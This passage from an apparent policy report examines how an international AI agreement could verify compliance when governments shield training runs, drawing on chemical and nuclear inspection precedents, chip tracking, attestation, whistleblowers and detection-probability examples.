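The evidence that governments see AI this way is strong. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The US military also uses Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps identify targets. The administration has declined to publish its framework for classified model testing.

China's national AI plan of 2017 aims for world leadership by 2030 and calls for civilian and military organisations to share advances. The Chinese military buys AI from civilian companies and universities. In July 2023, a revised counter-espionage law extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security. This gives Chinese companies another reason to be careful with foreign inspectors.

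This makes AI a harder case than chemicals. The United States had given up chemical weapons, so the President's exemption protected little that the country still wanted. If an AI agreement allowed the same exemption, a president could say that inspecting almost any large data centre "may pose a threat" to national security. The Clinton administration expected never to use the exemption, but under an AI agreement presidents might routinely use it to refuse inspections.

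#### Control over what inspectors see

The intermediary has considerable but incomplete control. BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* allow samples to go first to the leader of the American host team, who releases them to the inspectors. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless that leader agrees to extend it. The national body would have more influence under the reference agreement, because all contact between the company and the inspectorate passes through it.

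Governments have also gained control over what inspectors write down. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule that lets the host government photocopy inspectors' notebooks before they leave. The OPCW's own lawyers advised that the Convention made the notebooks inviolable, but the Executive Council kept the rule in January 1998. Smithson expected inspectors to stop recording frank doubts, especially since any government can bar an inspector from future visits without giving a reason.

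These three countries supported the treaty and probably wanted to protect their companies. Their example is a warning for the designers of an AI agreement, because an intermediary's control can grow through procedural decisions that each look reasonable. The agreement should let inspectors keep private notes, separate from the technical data that a host government may check for secrets.

The intermediary still cannot keep a refusal out of the inspectors' report.

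#### Other sources of information

The claim that inspectors lack other sources is the weakest of the three. The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration for years without the help of Syria's government, and data on chip sales and electricity use could similarly reveal a cluster that a National Authority had left out of its declaration. But finding a hidden cluster would not show what its chips were computing.

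A determined government could probably prevent inspectors from learning what happened inside a secret programme. It would have more trouble hiding a very large cluster, and it could not hide that it had refused to let inspectors in.

### Military AI

Most military use of AI would not need an exemption from the reference agreement, because the agreement covers training, not use. If a company declares a training run and an army later buys the finished model, the inspectors have no reason to ask what the army does with it. The American and Chinese militaries both buy from civilian developers, so those developers could declare some of the largest training runs behind military systems in the ordinary way.

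A government may want to keep some of its own training runs secret, perhaps because the training data come from intelligence work. Governments would almost certainly demand some protection for such runs. If the agreement excluded all military AI, as the EU's AI Act does, a state could put any sensitive project under its defence ministry so that the threshold would not apply to it.

The Euratom-style rule suggested for France, under which a state reports how many chips it withdraws for military use, would be safer, especially if the treaty limited the total. The limit determines how quickly a state could carry out a secret run above the illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of full speed, H100-class chips would need roughly these times:

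| Chips exempt from inspection | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19 months |
| 20,000 | 5 months |
| 50,000 | 2 months |

A limit of 5,000 chips would still allow a secret training run, but it would be slow, and other governments would have less to fear from it. The treaty should state the limit as total computing power, because newer chips are faster. It should also apply the limit to the whole country, so that five ministries could not claim 5,000 chips each.

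The United States and China might reject any limit low enough to be useful. Each would also have to reveal roughly how much computing power its military reserves for secret work. If they refused, the agreement could still cover commercial training, but it would give little warning of a military programme.

### Are China's regulators independent enough?

Some critics argue that AI treaty proposals rely too heavily on independent national regulators, which China's political system does not provide. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and the government, and their enforcement often follows political campaigns. In November 2020, for example, the authorities halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation.

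A regulator that depends on the leadership can be very effective when the leadership wants a rule enforced. The Ant Group case shows how quickly Chinese officials can stop a powerful company. That dependence endangers an AI agreement if the leadership wants a violation to continue.

Local governments may also protect companies from inspection. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed when Beijing sent central inspection teams that bypassed the provincial governments. Local governments also value AI companies and data centres for the investment and prestige they bring, so an AI authority that relied on provincial figures would need its own central teams.

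Central teams help when a province is deceiving the national government, but not when the national government is deceiving other countries, because the teams work for that government.

China's civil nuclear industry is the main example of inspection working without independent regulators. IAEA inspectors visit Chinese sites and work with the China Atomic Energy Authority, while the National Nuclear Safety Administration oversees safety. Both bodies are part of the state, yet the arrangement has produced competent technical oversight. But China is a recognised nuclear weapon state and chooses which civil sites to offer for inspection, so the IAEA has no comparable access to its weapons programme. The example is therefore encouraging for inspecting commercial data centres but provides little evidence about inspecting secret ones.

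The planned move of senior AI testing officials to the White House would create a similar weakness in the United States. An AI agreement should therefore judge every National Authority more on how well inspectors can check its figures than on its formal independence.

### What might discourage shielding

#### Reciprocity

The most direct reply to the argument is that if a government blocks inspectors at home, other governments will do the same. This happened under the chemical treaty. The United States delivered its industry declaration three years late, so European companies had to accept a larger share of the inspections. In 1999 European governments refused further inspections until the United States complied, and it submitted the declaration in May 2000. European pressure may have helped, but slow legislation and a dispute between American departments had also caused the delay, and both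 had ended by then.

Reciprocity can also discourage inspections. Tucker lists fear of a retaliatory request among the reasons governments had never requested a challenge inspection. Two rivals with secrets may reach an unspoken agreement not to request inspections of each other. Routine inspections are less vulnerable to this because the inspectorate chooses the sites and no government has to accuse another.

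An AI treaty could make reciprocity more predictable by stating in advance what a state would lose by refusing an inspection. A state that used a national security exemption might, for example, lose the right to request inspections elsewhere until it had answered the question that prompted the inspection request. In 2001 Tucker suggested a milder approach for chemical weapons inspections, in which President Bush would promise not to use the exemption. The United States could then have requested a challenge inspection without inviting the other country to claim the same exemption.

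#### Companies

Companies do not always want their government's protection. The American chemical industry supported the treaty's inspections, and Smithson found that it had not asked for the exemptions. When the Commerce Department argued with the OPCW about which parts of a site inspectors could enter, the companies were generally willing to compromise but the officials were not. The OPCW responded by repeatedly inspecting the same firms, which gave them a reason to press their government to settle.

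AI companies might behave similarly if inspections protected their business abroad. They also compete for chips, staff and customers, so one may notice that a rival is training a much larger model than it has declared. Company reports would be less useful if a government ran a secret project, because the firms best placed to know about it would probably be its contractors, which could lose valuable contracts and break secrecy laws by reporting it.

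#### Whistleblowers

People inside secret programmes have exposed some of the most important violations. Wasil notes that Iranian whistleblowers revealed their country's secret nuclear programme, after which the IAEA inspected it and found a violation. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov disclosed in 1991 that the Soviet Union had developed Novichok nerve agents. Russia arrested him and tried him for revealing state secrets but later dropped the charges.

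Such disclosures are unpredictable and can come years after a programme begins. A large training run can finish within weeks, so a warning would have to arrive much sooner to be useful. The reference agreement could require every state to let employees report undeclared runs directly to the inspectorate and to forbid reprisals against those who do. This would help engineers at commercial companies, but few governments would extend the same protection to people with access to classified work.

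#### Separating promotion from oversight

Moving oversight out of the office that promotes the national AI industry would remove one conflict of interest. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian reactors.

Congress left nuclear weapons production outside the new commission's authority. A similar division for AI would probably make declarations about commercial training more trustworthy without changing who was responsible for military clusters. The law would have to give the oversight body staff with security clearances, a right to enter military sites, and permission to tell the inspectorate when a ministry had refused it access, if it were to cover those clusters as well.

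## How an inspectorate can check what a National Authority tells it

Even a National Authority with no stake in its country's AI industry can make mistakes, and one that answers to a determined government can lie. An inspectorate should therefore use the authority's figures but check them against its own evidence before reaching an independent conclusion about whether the state is complying.

### Correct and complete declarations

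Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. According to an IAEA article, the committee that designed the present type of inspection agreement in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international inspection. The standard text, INFCIRC/153, requires each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. The IAEA checks the findings of this national system partly through its own measurements, much as it does with ABACC's. A competent national body can therefore save inspectors some effort but cannot exempt its country from inspection.

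This rule did not stop Iraq from running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists did some of their secret work in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors missed the secret work because they looked mainly at what Iraq had declared.

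After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA's board made clear that inspectors should verify the correctness and completeness of declarations, a position it repeated in March 1995, according to the IAEA (2013). A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Suppose the company suspected of having 30,000 chips had moved 10,000 of them to an undeclared warehouse. Inspectors would count 20,000 at the data centre, as declared, and miss the other 10,000.

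The IAEA's existing agreements allowed some methods of looking for undeclared activities, but other methods required new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for an extra agreement that each state can sign. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

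The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. An AI agreement should therefore put the equivalent powers in its main text, which every State Party has to accept.

### How the IAEA evaluates a whole country

About once a year, the IAEA reviews what it knows about a country in a state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the evaluation's three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific articles and information from other governments. Analysts compare the streams because a false figure is harder to maintain when it has to agree with evidence from elsewhere.

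For the third stream, the IAEA uses software that searches public sources for nuclear keywords and adds new material twice a day. The software labels each item by country and estimates its relevance. Analysts who specialise in particular countries then confirm or discard the items.

Krawec took 24 of the IAEA's tools and looked for a counterpart to each in AI, both for developing models and for the computing hardware. The study judges each counterpart by its technical difficulty, the international cooperation it would need, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon they could do so. It discusses three in detail:

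| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility today |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A shared database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and similar news | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of the computation they used | Medium, because developers would have to agree |
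| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | List of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand it |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments of how easily someone could start using each tool, not how well it would expose a lie. A treaty would create the body that could demand hardware lists, which would be the core of every declaration under the reference agreement. Voluntary reports would still be weak evidence, since companies choose what to disclose. The public database would be the most useful of the three against a dishonest government, although Krawec acknowledges it would always be incomplete.

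### Comparing exporters' and importers' figures

When a chemical crosses a border, two governments may declare the same shipment to the OPCW, which can compare their figures. A company that secretly diverted part of an import would have to deceive its own government, and the two figures would still differ unless the exporting government made a matching mistake.

In practice, most of the figures do not match. The table compares data from the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW 2025) with earlier data from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*.

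| Schedule 2 and 3 transfers between States Parties | Declared for 2019 | Declared for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the declaration threshold | 817 | 807 |
| Of these, transfers with discrepancies | 581 (71%) | 567 (70%) |
| States involved in discrepancies | 92 | 89 |

Most discrepancies probably have innocent causes. One country may count a shipment in December, when it leaves port, and the other in January, when it arrives. States may also apply different reporting thresholds, or record a chemical under the wrong customs code. According to the WTO, the member states have adopted guidelines to make reporting more uniform. The OPCW (2025) also held a meeting where 28 participants from 16 countries shared ways to find and resolve discrepancies. The rate has still hardly changed in four years.

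A diversion is hard to find among so many innocent errors. If one of the 567 discrepancies concealed a diversion, and investigators had time to examine 30 at random, they would have about a 5% chance of picking it. They could improve their chances by starting with the largest discrepancies and the most dangerous chemicals, but a careful smuggler would keep the discrepancy small and avoid those chemicals.

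Declarations match much more often for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the recipient had notified and declared 28 of them. Such transfers are rare, which makes them easier to track. But the rules are also stricter. Both governments must notify the OPCW of each shipment in advance instead of adding it to an annual total.

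AI chips would suit the stricter method because they are expensive and a manufacturer can give each one a serial number. If the exporting and importing authorities both reported the serial numbers before delivery, the inspectorate could match individual chips instead of reconciling two national totals months later. The importer would also have to report resales, or the inspectorate could trace chips only to their first buyer.

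### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Routine inspections mainly check the sites that a state has declared. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections, at about 4% of the sites open to them. In 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to a declaration, and in 11 they found an issue that required further attention. They recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious category of finding. This is good evidence that inspections improve declarations, but it provides little information about plants that nobody declared.

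Challenge inspections exist for such places. Yet no state had requested one by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States often accused each other of breaking the Convention during that time. The United States repeatedly accused Iran, for example, and Cuba accused the United States over Guantanamo Bay.

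*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) gives two reasons why states did not use the procedure in Syria. They seem to have feared the political risk, and a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. If inspectors had found nothing, for instance, the accused government could have cited the result as proof of innocence. Trapp helped negotiate the Convention as a technical adviser and later worked for the OPCW for 13 years.

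In 2013 the Executive Council told inspectors to visit any site in Syria that a State Party identified as part of the weapons programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or the states had resolved the matter themselves. No government ever used this right, even though the council could not block such a visit. The council's power to block a challenge inspection is therefore probably not the main reason governments have never requested one.

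Instead, the Director-General set up special teams with the Syrian government's consent. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and other countries. These missions have produced important findings without requiring one state to formally accuse another. But Trapp points out that in Syria the teams' terms depended on what the Syrian government, and later Russia, would support. This dependence also made it easier for critics to call the teams biased.

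*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. A request would have forced Assad's government to admit the inspectors or refuse openly, and would have shown that governments were willing to use the procedure. The risk was an inconclusive visit, which Assad's supporters could have presented as clearing his government.

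Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can also take the milder step of asking the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation. If its doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the member states. That would be too slow for AI, because a cluster of 50,000 H100-class chips could cross the illustrative threshold in about 60 days.

An OPCW team sent on a challenge inspection might have trouble arriving on time. By the end of May 2025, 20 States Parties had given the OPCW no usable information about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not named an airport or other entry point. For 107 countries, the OPCW had no record of which radio frequencies inspectors could use. An inspectorate for AI should settle these details before the agreement takes effect for a state, when a visa request does not yet imply an accusation.

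### Automatic triggers

The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would remove the need for an accuser, but it could fail if its data came from the government under suspicion. That government could prevent the trigger from activating by changing the grid readings or leaving a cloud company out of the report. At least some of the data should therefore come from other countries or from satellites.

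False alarms are a practical difficulty. If an inspectorate monitored 1,000 data centres and the trigger wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, it would face 120 false alarms a year, more than half the number of industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024. For most alarms, the inspectorate would have to ask for an explanation first and visit only if the answer was unconvincing.

The researchers' database of treaties also contains ten clauses that forbid states from interfering with one another's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 come from treaties between two states, but an AI agreement among many states should copy them, so that hiding a data centre's cooling equipment from satellites would itself be a violation.

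### Which AI methods work against a hostile government?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, which a state can use without the other side's help, from cooperative ones. The table applies this distinction to a government trying to hide a training run.

| Method | What it can show | If the host government is hostile |
|---|---|---|
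| Chip sales records | How many chips a country received | Works for imports if the seller reports honestly, but misses smuggled and home-made chips |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Works, but reveals little about computation |
| Electricity readings | Whether a known site uses more power than expected | Fails if the government controls the readings |
| Hardware attestation, in which a chip reports on itself | Where the chip is, and possibly what it has done | Works only while the chip's security holds |
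| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | May work, but the government can screen and frighten staff |
| On-site visits | The number of chips, and records of their use | The government can refuse, but not secretly |

Chip sales records are the best starting point because they can reveal a cluster before anyone knows where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites, which satellites could easily miss. Sales records are much less useful in a country that makes its own AI chips, because its government could falsify the records of both production and use.

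Location checks show why hardware attestation offers only partial protection. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world and sign its replies with a secret digital key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would mean that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A dishonest host could delay the reply but not speed it up. However, a host that extracted the key could put it in another device, leave that device at the declared site and take the chip elsewhere. A government that held thousands of chips would have many opportunities to try to extract a key.

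The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year. With 200 insiders, the chance of at least one report would be 87%:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With only 20 insiders, the chance would be 18%. Both figures assume that the insiders decide independently. Fear of the same secret police could silence all of them at once, so the real chances might be much lower.

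Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering by other states. If all six worked, a violator would struggle to evade them. But a government that refused all cooperation could block the devices, sensors and interviews, and could disconnect its chips from any outside system that receives their data. That would leave only whistleblowers and foreign intelligence, and other states may be unable to check an intelligence agency's claims.

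Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that unilateral methods can show another country's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. The researchers judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious work. States would need to install special verification hardware in the data centres and build a shared facility, checked by both sides, to examine sensitive data privately.

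Cooperative methods would still help against a hostile government, because a government that had accepted sensors would have to tamper with or remove them before starting a secret run. The treaty should make an unexplained removal a violation in itself, so that the inspectorate could report it without proving what the government was hiding.

### How collusion changes the odds

In this example, an inspectorate has three independent ways to discover a secret training programme in a country. The numbers are invented.

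| Source | Route to the inspectorate | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre logs | Through the National Authority | 30% |
| Electricity readings | Through the National Authority | 20% |
| Foreign chip sales records | Directly from the exporting country | 10% |

The programme escapes detection only if all three fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496, or 49.6%

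Now suppose the National Authority is helping to hide the programme and alters the logs and the electricity readings. The inspectorate can then detect the programme only from the foreign sales records, and its chance of doing so falls to 10%.

The longer the programme runs, the more likely the inspectorate is to detect it. Over five years, the chance of detection would be about 97% if the authority was honest and 41% if it was colluding. But a single training run might take only six months. If the chance of detection was spread evenly over the year, the inspectorate would have about a 29% chance of detecting the run before it finished if the authority was honest, and 5% if it was colluding.

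The example also shows that extra money is better spent on logs if the inspectorate mainly suspects companies, and on foreign records if it suspects the government. Doubling the logs' chance of detection to 60% would raise the total to 71% under an honest authority, but would leave it at 10% under a colluding one. Doubling the foreign records' chance to 20% would raise the total only to 55% under an honest authority, but would double it to 20% under a colluding one.

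A real inspectorate would not know these percentages, and its sources might not be independent even without collusion. For example, if satellite analysts looked only at sites named in chip sales records, one missing record could hide a site from both methods. The inspectorate should trace each piece of evidence back to whoever first recorded it and count two reports from the same origin as one.

### What better monitoring gives away

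Adding sources would raise the chance of detection, but Daley warns that better monitoring also reveals more secrets. Even totals of chip use, collected over months, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Governments would also have to worry about what future AI systems could learn from the stored data.

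Daley describes a cycle that could follow. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves other governments less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in those countries use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. A technical improvement could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

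Negotiators faced a similar conflict over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Scientists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

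The cycle is a serious risk, but Daley's proposals could slow it. Governments could test monitoring equipment together before negotiating, and publish how much it detects and how much information it leaks. They would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, but opponents would find it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement was close.

The inspectorate could also collect data only as often as it needs to. Monthly totals would normally give some warning of a five-month run on 20,000 H100-class chips, but a cluster of 100,000 could cross the illustrative threshold in about a month, so the inspectorate would need weekly totals for it. Hourly readings would reveal much more about a laboratory's work, and the inspectorate should ask for them only when the totals are inconsistent.
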